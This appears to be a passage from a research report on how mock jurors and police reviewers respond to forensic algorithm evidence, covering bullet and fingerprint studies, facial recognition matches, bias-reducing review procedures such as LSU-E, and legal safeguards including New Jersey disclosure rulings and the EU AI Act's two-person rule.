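*Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) tested testimony about an algorithm that compares bullets. Raised strips inside a gun barrel, called lands, leave scratches on each bullet. A firearms examiner normally compares the scratches on two bullets under a microscope and decides whether they are similar enough to have come from the same gun. The algorithm scans the scratches in 3D and turns each land's scratches into a profile of peaks and dips. It scores each pair of profiles from 0 to 1, then averages the scores for the best alignment of the two bullets. Like a facial similarity score, this average measures resemblance, not the probability of a common source.

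The researchers recruited US adults online and analysed the answers of the 569 who passed two attention checks. Participants read testimony about Richard Cole, accused of trying to rob a convenience store. The only evidence against him was a comparison between a bullet from the store and a gun found in a car.

The testimony came in 12 versions. In each, the examiner concluded that the bullets came from the same gun, that they did not match, or that the comparison was inconclusive. In half the versions, the examiner also reported a score from the algorithm, which always supported the examiner's conclusion, and one of the algorithm's developers testified about how it worked and what its limits were. Half the versions included pictures of the inside of a barrel, a fired bullet and scratch marks under a microscope. In those versions, participants who read about the algorithm also saw charts of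 its results.

| Examiner's conclusion | Algorithm's score, where reported | Participants | Would convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 0.989 | 182 | 62% |
| Inconclusive | 0.34 | 191 | 7% |
| No match | 0.034 | 196 | 5% |

The examiner's conclusion had by far the largest effect. Participants also estimated the probability that Cole had committed the crime and that the gun had been used in it. Neither the algorithm (p = 0.93 for Cole and 0.75 for the gun) nor the pictures (p = 0.65 and 0.20) significantly affected those estimates. The effects of both on verdicts fell just short of significance (p = 0.056 for the algorithm and 0.069 for the pictures), so the experiment does not rule out a modest effect.

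Many participants understood that a match with the gun did not prove that Cole had fired it. Those who heard that the bullets matched but would not convict estimated, on average, a 76% chance that the gun was involved and a 60% chance that Cole was. Jurors in a facial recognition case would need to draw a similar distinction, because a correct match may prove that the defendant was in a shop without proving that he stole anything.

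### Ratings at the top of the scale

Rogers and Vanderplas also asked participants how credible, reliable and scientific the evidence was. Almost everyone gave high ratings, whichever version they had read. On a seven-point scale, 89% called the examiner's comparison "moderately" or "extremely" reliable, and 94% gave the examiner's credibility one of the top two ratings. For the credibility of the algorithm's developer, 250 of 259 participants chose one of the top two ratings.

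This bunching makes it hard to tell whether the algorithm increased trust, because someone who already considers an examiner "extremely reliable" cannot choose a higher rating after learning that an algorithm agrees. A large fall in trust would have been visible, so the ratings suggest that the algorithm and pictures did not make people much more sceptical, though these additions may still have had some effect.

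The probability estimates are better evidence because they were spread more widely and had room to rise or fall. But the transcript gave participants little reason to doubt the examiner. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest adding information about error rates and wrongful convictions, a tougher cross-examination and instructions from a judge. An algorithm might matter more to jurors who have just learned that examiners make mistakes.

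Some results in the article's supplement are some evidence against the idea that technology dazzles jurors. Participants who read about the algorithm thought that firearms examiners made mistakes more often (p = 0.001), perhaps because it drew attention to how subjective the usual method is. They also felt they understood the examiner's own comparison less well (p = 0.001), although that part of the testimony was the same. Pictures made the case against Cole seem slightly weaker (p = 0.024), but the researchers analysed many questions, so this result could easily be due to chance. They also advise against relying on the analyses of mistakes and understanding, which leave out the answers that few people chose.

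Participants found the algorithm harder to understand than the examiner's method. Of the 259 who read about both, 81% rated their understanding of the examiner's method in the top two points of a five-point scale, compared with 61% for the algorithm. Nobody tested whether they had understood either one.

### What jurors make of the numbers

Rogers and Vanderplas worried that participants might mistake the algorithm's score for the probability that the gun was involved. They found no sign that participants' estimates moved towards the scores. But the highest score always came with a conclusion of "same gun" and the lowest with "no match", so the scores were mostly in line with the estimates participants were already likely to give. The examiner also explained in words what each score meant. A face match stated with confidence, but with a score of 0.6 and no explanation, would be a harder test.

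Earlier research gives more reason for concern. Rogers and Vanderplas cite an experiment by Brandon Garrett, the law professor who argues for glass-box models, and two colleagues. Mock jurors read about fingerprint software that expressed its result as a likelihood ratio. Some were told that the observed similarity was 10 times more likely if the prints came from the same person, and others were given ratios of up to 100,000. The groups' estimates of the chance that the defendant had left the print did not differ significantly.

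Those numbers should lead to very different conclusions. If other evidence gives a defendant a 1% chance of being the source, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to about 9%, and a ratio of 100,000 to 99.9%. Jurors who treat the two alike will put too much trust in the weaker evidence, too little in the stronger, or both. Giving jurors a likelihood ratio instead of a similarity score would be more correct, but it might not help them trust a match the right amount.

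The form of a statistic can also affect how people judge a match. In a study of DNA evidence by the psychologist Jonathan Koehler, which Rogers and Vanderplas also describe, people were more likely to believe that the suspect was the source when they saw the same statistic as a probability instead of a frequency. Koehler also asked how many people in a population of 500,000 would match by chance. Of those who saw a probability, 42% answered correctly, compared with 61% of those who saw a frequency.

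For faces, the equivalent question is how many strangers in the gallery would score above the threshold. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of 500,000, about five would. A juror who works this out has a reason to ask about the other four. Jurors may ask that question more readily if they hear "one in 100,000" rather than "a probability of 0.001%", but nobody appears to have tested this with face matches.

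### The expert's experience and certainty

The technology may matter less to jurors than the person who describes it. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016) varied whether the forensic method was high-tech, whether scientists had tested it, and how much experience the examiner had. The examiner's experience had a large and consistent effect on how strong the evidence seemed. The sophistication of the technology had no effect, and scientific testing mattered only in an online version of the experiment, not in a more realistic one.

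Schweitzer (2016), in *Communicating Forensic Science*, gives more detail about the project. The researchers wrote two fictional cases, one based on a bite mark and one on fingerprints. They first gave written summaries to 441 people online. They then filmed trials of 35 to 40 minutes in a mock courtroom, with law faculty playing the lawyers and a forensic scientist as the expert. Groups of six to eight people, 318 in all, watched a trial and deliberated until they reached a verdict or ran out of time. Most had reported for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, and been excused. The realistic setting makes these results more convincing than those of most mock trials.

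The expert's experience did not directly affect verdicts, but it did affect how people saw the evidence, which was the best predictor of their verdicts. Schweitzer finds the reliance on experience troubling because there is no evidence that more experienced forensic scientists are more accurate. The concern also applies to faces, since White and colleagues found that passport staff with more years in the job were no better at checking candidate lists. A juror is right to prefer a trained facial examiner to an untrained detective, but the number of cases either has worked on is a poor guide to how good they are.

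The expert's certainty affected verdicts much more. In a second experiment, with 222 people online and 308 in person, individual jurors were more than three times as likely to vote guilty when the expert said the defendant was definitely the source as when the expert called the evidence "consistent" with him. Other forensic evidence that favoured the defendant had little effect at first, but after deliberation it mattered almost as much as the expert's certainty. Most mock trials, including the one with the bullets, leave out deliberation, so they would not show such a change.

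Some changes of wording matter little. Springer, a research assistant at a US centre for forensic statistics, summarises research in which the strength of the language experts used to express a match had little effect on jurors. Jurors may listen for whether the expert has declared a match and pay less attention to the exact phrase. They may hear "consistent with" as a different conclusion rather than a more modest version of the same one. If so, replacing "identified" with another confident term will not make jurors much more cautious.

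### Challenging the match

A third experiment in Schweitzer's project, with 241 people online and 250 in person, tested whether an expert's admission that errors are possible would make jurors more careful. The admission made the bite mark evidence less persuasive but the fingerprint evidence somewhat more persuasive. Schweitzer suggests that the effect depends on what jurors already believe about the method. Someone who trusts fingerprints may see the admission as a sign of honesty, while someone unsure about bite marks may take it as confirmation of their doubts. It is therefore hard to predict how jurors would react to the same admission about facial recognition.

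Disagreement between experts has also produced mixed results. In a 2026 experiment at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, 225 people read a summary of a criminal trial. One of the five groups read a version with no fingerprint evidence. The other four versions varied in whether the fingerprints matched and whether one expert testified or two experts disagreed. As with the bullets, the forensic conclusion affected verdicts more than how it was presented. A match significantly increased guilty verdicts, but disagreement between the experts had no significant effect, whether or not the prints matched.

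A much larger experiment, Mitchell and Garrett's *Battling to a draw* (2021), found that a defence expert can neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. The study gave 1,716 adults a mock robbery trial and tested three kinds of defence testimony: explaining the general risk of error, saying that this print was unsuitable for comparison, or concluding that the defendant had not left it. CSAFE, the centre where Springer works, describes such testimony as potentially more effective and reliable than cross-examination for teaching jurors about the limits of fingerprints.

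The two results may be compatible. If the Alabama groups were equal in size, the comparison between one expert and two involved only about 90 people on each side, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The experts' arguments may also have differed. In a facial recognition case, a defence expert could point out that the probe image was too small or that the algorithm ranked other people higher, as King did for Williams. Jurors might find such facts about the particular match more useful than a general warning.

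General warnings can make jurors more cautious without making them better at judging evidence. In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak eyewitness identification. Some heard a standard instruction from the judge, and others heard one that New Jersey's courts had written to explain the weaknesses of memory and lineups. The odds of a guilty verdict were 2.55 times as high with the standard instruction as with the New Jersey one. But the New Jersey instruction did not help jurors tell the strong identification from the weak one.

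In signal detection terms, the instruction changed the jurors' criterion but not their sensitivity. It would protect some innocent defendants but also lead to more acquittals when the identification was sound. A warning that every face match is "only a lead" might have the same effect, because it applies equally to a clear photograph and a face 20 pixels wide.

Teaching jurors what to look for could do better. LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023), in *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors*, found that a film of about four and a half minutes on fingerprints and shoe and tyre marks helped people evaluate an expert's testimony. A film about faces would also have to address people's confidence in their own ability to recognise them, which is much less of a problem with tyre marks.

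### What people believe before they hear the evidence

Schweitzer's results suggest that jurors' existing beliefs about a method affect how they respond to testimony about it. Ritchie (2022), in *Public Attitudes Towards the Use of Face Recognition Technology*, describes a survey of more than 3,000 people in the UK, Australia and the United States. In the 2021 article on that research, 83% accepted facial recognition in court alongside other evidence, but only 34% accepted it as the sole evidence. Biometric Update's *Different responses worldwide to facial recognition in criminal justice report suggests* reports that Americans were more willing than others to accept a conviction based on a match alone. It also reports that many respondents, particularly in the UK, doubted the technology's accuracy and that there was some confusion about how accurate it was.

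Most people's stated view is therefore close to the official police position that a match needs supporting evidence. But jurors who want other evidence might be satisfied by a lineup identification that itself depended on the match, as in Williams's case.

More recent figures come from a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, which Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray describe on the University of Reading's research blog. Only about 10% felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when facial recognition is used. Almost 80% were comfortable with police using it to search for people on watchlists, about the same as in a UK survey in 2020. Trust in the police to use it responsibly had fallen from 63% to about 55%. Support for its use in criminal investigations remained high, at 89%.

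Ritchie and Gray say that public awareness has not always kept up with improvements in accuracy. They report that the system UK police use to search their databases returns the correct identity in 99% of cases. That figure agrees with the National Physical Laboratory's test, but it applies only to searches with good photographs in which the person was in the gallery. A juror could easily take it to mean that 99% of matches are correct. Learning how accurate the technology has become could therefore make people more likely to rely on it too much if they do not also learn what the figures measure.

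People can support the technology and still worry about its errors. In a survey for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, 49% of respondents believed facial recognition might work less well for some demographic groups. In an Opinium poll, more than three in five Britons feared being wrongly implicated by it (McDonald, 2026, *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*). Such worries might make jurors more sceptical of a match. But poll respondents imagine themselves as the innocent person, while jurors see a defendant whom police and prosecutors already consider guilty. None of these surveys asked people to reach a verdict, so they cannot show which attitude would prevail in court.

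### Faces that jurors can compare for themselves

Jurors are used to recognising faces, so they can compare a surveillance still with the defendant and form an opinion without the expert they would need to interpret scratches on a bullet. In the Maryland label experiment, volunteers were more likely to trust themselves than a computer to identify someone. That confidence comes largely from recognising friends and relatives, which people do well even in poor images. But the defendant is usually a stranger, and people make many errors when they match strangers' faces.

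Jurors also tend to overestimate other people's ability to identify faces. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (2025) reviews research on how laypeople assess witnesses' memories and concludes that they are prone to trust identifications too much. It also cites the US National Registry of Exonerations, which by May 2025 had recorded 3,676 exonerations since 1989, of which 995 (27%) involved a mistaken witness. A juror who thinks the still looks like the defendant may therefore be too ready to believe a witness who agrees.

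Pictures could also have a different effect with faces. Most of the pictures in the bullet experiment illustrated the method, and few people could have used them to check the examiner's conclusion. Jurors who see two photographs of faces may try to make the comparison themselves, and the way an expert arranges the photographs can affect the result.

McNeill, Suchomska and Strathie (2015), in *Expert facial comparison evidence*, tested a technique that experts have used in British courts, in which gridlines drawn between two photographs connect corresponding parts of the faces. They showed 87 students 24 pairs of faces, half of them matching, and blurred one face in each pair to imitate a security camera. Every student judged each pair once with gridlines and once without.

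The lines, which were meant to help people check the resemblance, made them less accurate. Average scores fell from 8.5 out of 12 to 8.1. The whole difference came from pairs of different people, which students more often mistook for the same person when they saw the lines. If accuracy on matching pairs did not change, these averages imply that students wrongly accepted about a third of the non-matching pairs without lines and about 40% with them.

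McNeill and colleagues report similar results for other displays. One joins half of one face to half of another. A London court saw such a composite in 2007, during the prosecution of the Metropolitan Police over the shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom officers had mistaken for a suspected bomber, Hussein Osman. In earlier experiments, neatly aligned composites of two different people made viewers more likely to think they were seeing one person. Videos in which one face gradually replaces another had the same effect, except when the images were degraded. The videos never improved accuracy.

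These experiments did not include a trial, and the students were not trained examiners. The displays also differ from an algorithm's heatmap, which colours parts of a face instead of lining them up. But like many heatmaps, they direct attention to similarities, and faces found by searching for lookalikes will have plenty of them. McNeill and colleagues suggest that gridlines encourage people to compare separate features when they would do better to look at the whole face. Trained examiners also compare feature by feature, but unlike a juror who sees only the finished diagram, they take their time and know which differences matter.

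The examiner's conclusion probably dominates less with faces than it did in the bullet and fingerprint trials. A juror who thinks the faces look different may reject an expert's match, which would be a useful check. But when the faces look alike, the juror may feel that the match has been confirmed twice, by the expert and by their own comparison. The label experiments suggest that hearing the answer first makes people more inclined to say "same". In *Facial Recognition and Image Comparison Evidence*, Edmond, White and colleagues draw on decades of research on face perception to argue that courts' conventional ways of using images to identify people are misguided.

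Having 12 jurors does not solve this, because they all see the same pair of faces and hear the same expert, so they can make the same mistake. The reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' study accepted 21% of the false matches that passed the strictest thresholds. If each juror had a 21% chance of accepting a false match, and their errors were independent, a majority would accept it only about 0.5% of the time. But the 21% is an average over several pairs, and with an especially close lookalike, most of the jury could be wrong before deliberation begins.

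## Safeguards in procedure and law, and the evidence for them

By the time a jury hears about a face match, a reviewer, a detective and often a witness have already accepted it. Most proposed safeguards therefore apply when someone first compares the faces, and control what that person sees and in what order. Legal rules usually apply later, by requiring a second opinion or letting the defence examine how police arrived at the match.

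### One search, step by step

The psychologists Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published the most developed procedure, Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E), in 2021. Examiners start with the evidence from the crime and form an opinion of it before they see anything about a suspect. This order is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which the suspect's print suggests what to look for in an unclear print from the crime scene, and the examiner then counts those features as a match. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of the FBI's false fingerprint identification of a man named Mayfield, to which such reasoning contributed.

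LSU-E excludes information that doesn't help with the task, such as a suspect's criminal record. Examiners see the rest in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant each item is. *Operation makalu air crash*, which applies the method to identifying crash victims, recommends starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a tool that laboratories can use to apply the method.

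Suppose police have a still of a robber, and a search returns ten candidates. Under LSU-E, the review could go like this:

1. A colleague who will not judge the faces runs the search and withholds the scores, ranks and personal details.
2. The reviewer examines the still alone and writes down what it shows. The left ear and part of the jaw are clear, but a cap hides the hairline. If the still shows too little of the face, the reviewer stops here.
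3. The reviewer compares the still with each candidate and records a rating from −3 (certainly different) to +3 (certainly the same), with reasons. Candidate D gets −1 because his earlobe seems to have a different shape.
4. The colleague reveals that D had the highest score.
5. The reviewer may change the rating, but the file keeps the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change.
6. A second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first one's answer.

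Stewart and Kukucka recommend most of these steps for facial recognition, but the second comes from the general method. They also describe a stricter version in which the reviewer never sees the scores.

If the reviewer raises D's rating from −1 to +2 in step 5, a report containing only the final rating would suggest that the reviewer and the algorithm independently reached the same conclusion. The full file shows that the reviewer's own comparison led to the opposite conclusion, so a detective can ask about the earlobe. The original form of the method also restricted which changes an examiner could make after seeing the suspect's material, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*.

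Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that recording a change does not prevent it. The record also helps only if someone reads it, and in Robert Williams's case, the examiner's notes on the poor image never reached the detective. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on face matching, so the evidence for it comes from tests of its parts, mostly in other fields.

### Whether judging first protects the final answer

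In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make better decisions if they commit to a judgment before seeing an AI's advice. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials who use RisCanvi reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

In the first experiment, 150 Spanish adults judged three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all to innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

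One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. Everyone could answer "high", "medium" or "low". The table shows how many people gave the correct answer in the third case, where the AI was wrong.

| Answer | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
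| Own judgement | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The large difference in the first row is between people who had already seen wrong advice and people who had not yet seen any. The second row matters more for police work, because a detective would act on the answer the reviewer gives after seeing the algorithm's output. The difference in that row was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.256). Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the wrong advice and 32 were right afterwards.

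Few people adopted the wrong rating. Among those who judged first, only ten did, and the other 32 wrong answers were "medium". Wrong advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it persuaded them. In a face search, changing a judgement from "different" to "inconclusive" would do less harm than changing it to "same", as long as the detective did not treat an inconclusive comparison as a lead.

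In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases with clearer statements. They rated the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high), and the AI was wrong in three cases. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, those who judged before seeing the AI's advice gave an average rating of 18.1, and those who had already seen it gave 28.2. Again, the advantage did not last. Once they had seen the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

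People who judged without advice also did worse when the advice was right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who had seen correct advice judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of people who had not seen it. In the second experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly on the guilty or innocent cases taken separately, and Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct advice may be less useful than it seems. But the overall pattern still favoured people who had seen the advice (p = 0.022), whose ratings were two to three and a half points closer to the correct end of the scale, so correct advice probably helped a little.

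Agudo and colleagues recommend that a person decide first and use the AI as a second opinion, with someone else resolving any disagreement, though they did not test that last step. Two experiments they cite offer some support for deciding first. In one, people estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and they were most accurate when they made one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another after. In the other, people tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed it less often when it was wrong, but still sometimes did.

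Face-matching studies have not settled whether judging the faces before seeing a label helps. Hua and colleagues' participants and Ng's examiners all judged first, and in both studies people abandoned some correct answers after seeing a wrong label. Neither study had a group that saw the label first, so neither shows whether people would have done worse that way.

### Delaying information or leaving it out

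Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, defend an experiment that tested the order of information more directly. They asked 308 laypeople to assess a fictitious offender's risk of reoffending, using a standard scoring tool. Some saw only the information the tool required. Others also saw irrelevant details, either before or after they used the tool. The irrelevant details biased assessments as much when people saw them after using the tool as when they saw them before.

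Kukucka and a colleague objected that the study did not fully test LSU-E, which would have excluded the irrelevant details altogether. They also noted that the researchers told everyone the correct score from the tool, which would not happen in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that forensic psychologists often have no clear rule for deciding which details are irrelevant, but agreed that researchers still need to test the complete method with experts.

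The order made no difference in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* either. Participants decided how people with a single gunshot wound had died. They changed conclusions based on the autopsy to fit other information about the case, even when they saw the autopsy first. The researchers suggest that order matters least when the physical evidence is very clear or provides very little information. If the same is true of faces, recording a first judgement will help reviewers least with blurred stills, where they are most likely to need protection.

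These studies support leaving out irrelevant information more strongly than delaying it. A face reviewer doesn't need a criminal record to compare two photographs, and candidates shown with one received more than half of the identifications in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. Hiding the record should therefore not reduce accuracy. A similarity score is different because it helps show whether two faces match.

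### What hiding the score costs

If nobody uses an accurate algorithm's score, people will miss some correct answers. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the average person would have got about seven fewer of the 84 pairs right without seeing the computer's decisions. The loss could be greater in a long candidate list, where a true match usually scores higher than the other candidates.

Defenders of hidden scores can reply that the reviewer need not see the score for the agency to use it. Someone else can combine the two opinions afterwards. If the reviewer and the algorithm make independent errors, the calculation is:

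odds after = odds before × LR(score) × LR(reviewer)

Here LR is the likelihood ratio of each result. Suppose one candidate in 20 is the right person, so the odds before the comparison are 1 to 19. The candidate's score is 28 times as likely for a true match as for a non-match, which raises the probability to about 60%. Howard and colleagues' unaided volunteers were 3.7 times as likely to say "same" about a matching pair as about a non-matching one. If a reviewer as accurate as those volunteers says "same", the probability rises to 84%. If the reviewer does not, it falls to 35%.

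Keeping the reviewer blind would raise the result of this calculation only slightly, from 81% to 84%. The lower figure is based on volunteers who saw a "same" label, whose own answer of "same" was 2.9 times as likely for a true match as for a false one. The larger danger is that a detective will skip the calculation and count the score twice.

The reply also depends on an agency knowing how its algorithm and its reviewers perform on images like the one in the case. Few agencies could show this for surveillance stills. Research on averaging human and algorithmic ratings also found that adding a much weaker reviewer's opinion can make the result worse.

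### Shuffling, fillers and a second examiner

Several proposals change the candidate list or who checks it. The table shows what researchers appear to have tested.

| Proposal | Evidence from faces | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the scores | Tested, with no clear overall effect on false identifications | Altered fingerprint scores had no significant overall effect on missed matches |
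| Shuffle the candidates | No comparison of shuffled and ranked lists | Mixed results with fingerprints |
| Add people known to be innocent | Only argued for | Standard practice in eyewitness lineups |
| Show one candidate at a time | Tested, with no clear benefit | Research on eyewitness lineups |
| Use a blind second examiner | Only tests of the harm from knowing an earlier answer | Dutch police use it for fingerprints |

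Fingerprint specialists have gone furthest in putting these ideas into practice. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how the Dutch police try to reduce bias and error in their database searches, and proposes their system as a benchmark for others. Stewart and Kukucka cite it for the proposal to remove the score and shuffle the candidates. The paper describes good practice and comes partly from the Dutch police, so it is not an independent test of whether the system prevents errors.

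Shuffling stops a reviewer from favouring the first face just because it is first. But it also removes a useful guide to where a true match is likely to be. A reviewer with 200 shuffled candidates would have to examine all of them with equal care, and people become less accurate as lists get longer. One compromise would be to shuffle only the software's top ten candidates. The reviewer would still benefit from the software's ranking without knowing which of the ten it put first.

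Adding photographs of people known to be innocent, called fillers, to face search results would reveal errors that now go undetected. In an eyewitness lineup, all but one of the photographs are usually fillers, so a witness who picks a filler has made a mistake. Rouse cites a study in which about 37% of witnesses did so. A face search has no such check because every candidate is a potential suspect. Stewart and Kukucka suggest using photographs of similar-looking people who died before the crime.

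Suppose an agency adds ten fillers, photos of people known to be innocent, to each list of ten candidates. Over 100 searches, its reviewers pick 15 fillers and 45 candidates. If the fillers look as much like the culprits as the innocent candidates do, reviewers have probably also picked about 15 innocent candidates, which would make about a third of the agency's 45 leads wrong. Agencies can't estimate this error rate from ordinary casework because they rarely learn which candidates were innocent.

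Good enough fillers are hard to find. The candidates are the closest lookalikes among perhaps millions of people, and a much smaller collection of photographs of the dead would contain fewer close ones. Reviewers would then reject the fillers too easily, and the agency would underestimate its error rate. Fillers also lengthen the list, which may cause mistakes.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time because witnesses who see a whole lineup may choose whoever looks most like the culprit. A face search reviewer, however, can look at the original face throughout. In Naser and colleagues' experiment with lists of 50 candidates, false identifications averaged about 40% when the faces appeared one at a time and 28% when they appeared in a grid. The groups were small, but the results don't support changing the layout based on lineup research alone.

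The evidence for blind verification is stronger, since opinions attributed to other people influenced decisions about faces in experiments by Curley and colleagues and by Howard and colleagues. The Dutch fingerprint system includes blind checks in its workflow, according to *Digital capture of fingerprints in a disaster victim identification setting*, which describes how specialists identified victims of flight MH17.

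Howard and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much blinding the second reviewer would help with faces. Their volunteers accepted 19% of false matches when they saw no label and 25% when the label said "same". Two reviewers working independently at the 19% rate would both accept a false match 3.6% of the time. If the second knew that the first had said "same", and so accepted 25%, the figure would rise to about 4.8%. Blinding would therefore prevent about a quarter of the false matches that both reviewers would otherwise accept, but it would not help when two faces are so similar that almost anyone would confuse them.

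### Warnings, accuracy statements and training

Warning reviewers about the danger is easier than reorganising their work, but recent tests give little reason to rely on it. In a 2026 study by Naser and colleagues, telling participants to ignore the percentages did not help. In a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, participants were not protected from the system's errors by knowing its true overall accuracy, which does not show which match is false.

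A more specific reminder may work better. Stewart and Kukucka suggest telling reviewers that the culprit may not be on the list. A similar warning greatly reduced false identifications in one of the lineup experiments that Kovera cited in Williams's case. Nobody appears to have tested this reminder in facial recognition searches.

Training is also less common than the official rules might suggest. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report finding that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. They describe the benefits of training in face comparison as small and inconsistent. Experience helps only when people learn whether their answers were right, and a reviewer who sends a name to a detective may never find out. Regular tests with known answers would provide that feedback and show an agency which reviewers it should not use.

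### What the defence may see

If these safeguards fail or police don't use them, a defendant may still be able to challenge the match in court. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey's Appellate Division gave defendants an early and unusually broad right to information about a facial recognition search.

In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a gun and took $8,950. A New Jersey intelligence centre searched for a match to a still from the security video and found none. It offered to try again with a better image, but detectives sent the footage to the New York police instead. A New York detective chose a new still and identified Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees, one of whom had not been present during the robbery, then picked him from photo arrays.

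Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 kinds of information about the search. Prosecutors provided two of them, the matched photograph with its score and the top ten candidates with theirs. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the software had merely supplied a photograph and that the witnesses had provided the grounds for arrest. Rouse calls this argument witness-washing.

The appeals court rejected it. The judges said that if the search found the wrong man, the witnesses had no chance to pick the right one, so the software's reliability affected the value of their identifications. They added that the search might also point to other suspects. They ordered prosecutors to obtain all 13 items, even though another state's police had run the search.

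But the court allowed the witnesses' identifications at trial. It held that the reason police suspect someone has no bearing on whether a photo array is unfairly suggestive. Kovera's criticism of the lineup in Williams's case suggests that the reason can matter when the suspect is a lookalike found by software.

Arteaga never received the remaining information. Prosecutors said they could not provide it, largely because the search had taken place in New York, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could return to his family. His plea does not show whether the match was correct. The head of the state public defender's forensic unit told New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were still failing to hand over such information.

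Three years later, the state's highest court narrowed the right. Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, wrote for a unanimous court that defendants do not automatically get all 13 items. Prosecutors in that murder case must identify the software and database and explain how police used them, but they do not have to hand over the source code or other trade secrets unless the defendant shows a particular need. Fasciale added that a fair trial will require at least the basic information in most cases.

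| Information | What a defence expert could learn | Under the 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Original and edited probe images | Whether the image was clear enough and whether editing changed the face | Required |
| Other candidates | Whether the software ranked someone else higher | Required |
| Scale of the scores | Whether the defendant's score was high or low | Required |
| Software version and error rates | How often the software fails, if the test images were comparable | Required |
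| Source code | Whether the program contains faults | Only if the defendant shows a particular need |

Most of the items that prosecutors must disclose help in judging a particular match. In Miles's case, police had searched with an Instagram photograph. He ranked eighth on one list of ten, while pictures of him took all of the top five places on another. A jury told only of a "positive match", the phrase in the police report, would not know how much the results of the two searches differed.

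Disclosing source code would help less than its prominence in these disputes suggests. A neural network's behaviour depends mainly on parameters it learned in training, so reading the code would not show how the network performs on a dark, blurred face. This is one reason Garrett and Rudin want interpretable models instead. Testing the same version of the software on similar images would be more informative than reading its code. Arteaga's lawyers also asked which "nodal points" the software measured, but a modern network has no list of named facial points to disclose.

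Disclosure can give lawyers, experts and jurors a much better basis for judging a match, but it comes too late to help the reviewer or the detective. In *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), EPIC welcomes a duty to disclose that should at least prevent New Jersey prosecutors from relying on a witness's identification while concealing the facial recognition search. Disclosure does not help a defendant who pleads guilty before receiving the information.

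### Two people must confirm

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The rule covers searches of a database for an unknown face, but not one-to-one checks.

The main exception is that police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which run most of the searches discussed here, need not follow the two-person rule where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act still prohibits police from relying solely on a search of recorded footage to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

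Under the original Act, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so when police forces must comply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

A second reviewer can help catch false matches. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained reviewers accepted 21% of the hardest false matches and 67% of true ones. If two such reviewers judged independently and both had to accept a match, they would accept only 4.4% of those false matches, but also only 45% of the true ones. Real reviewers' judgments would not be fully independent, because some lookalikes fool more people than others. If half of the false matches each fooled 2% of reviewers and the other half each fooled 40%, the average would still be 21%, but two reviewers would both accept 8% of the false matches.

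The rule's advantage over a single opinion therefore depends on what "separately" means in practice. The Act does not expressly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer, or either person to judge the faces before seeing the score. Its introductory text allows the system's operator to be one of the two and suggests that an automatic log of both confirmations could be enough. Two people who each see a score of 99% and click "confirm" could fit that description. A second examiner had also approved Williams's match. Detroit's new rules require more than one examiner to agree, but they also give the detective more information about the image.

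### A reliability test for machine evidence

In the United States, a committee of the federal courts has proposed a new Rule of Evidence 707 for machine-generated evidence. It would extend the standard that Rule 702 sets for expert witnesses, whose testimony must help the jury, rest on enough facts and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. Rule 707 would cover a machine's output presented without an expert, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet that standard. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

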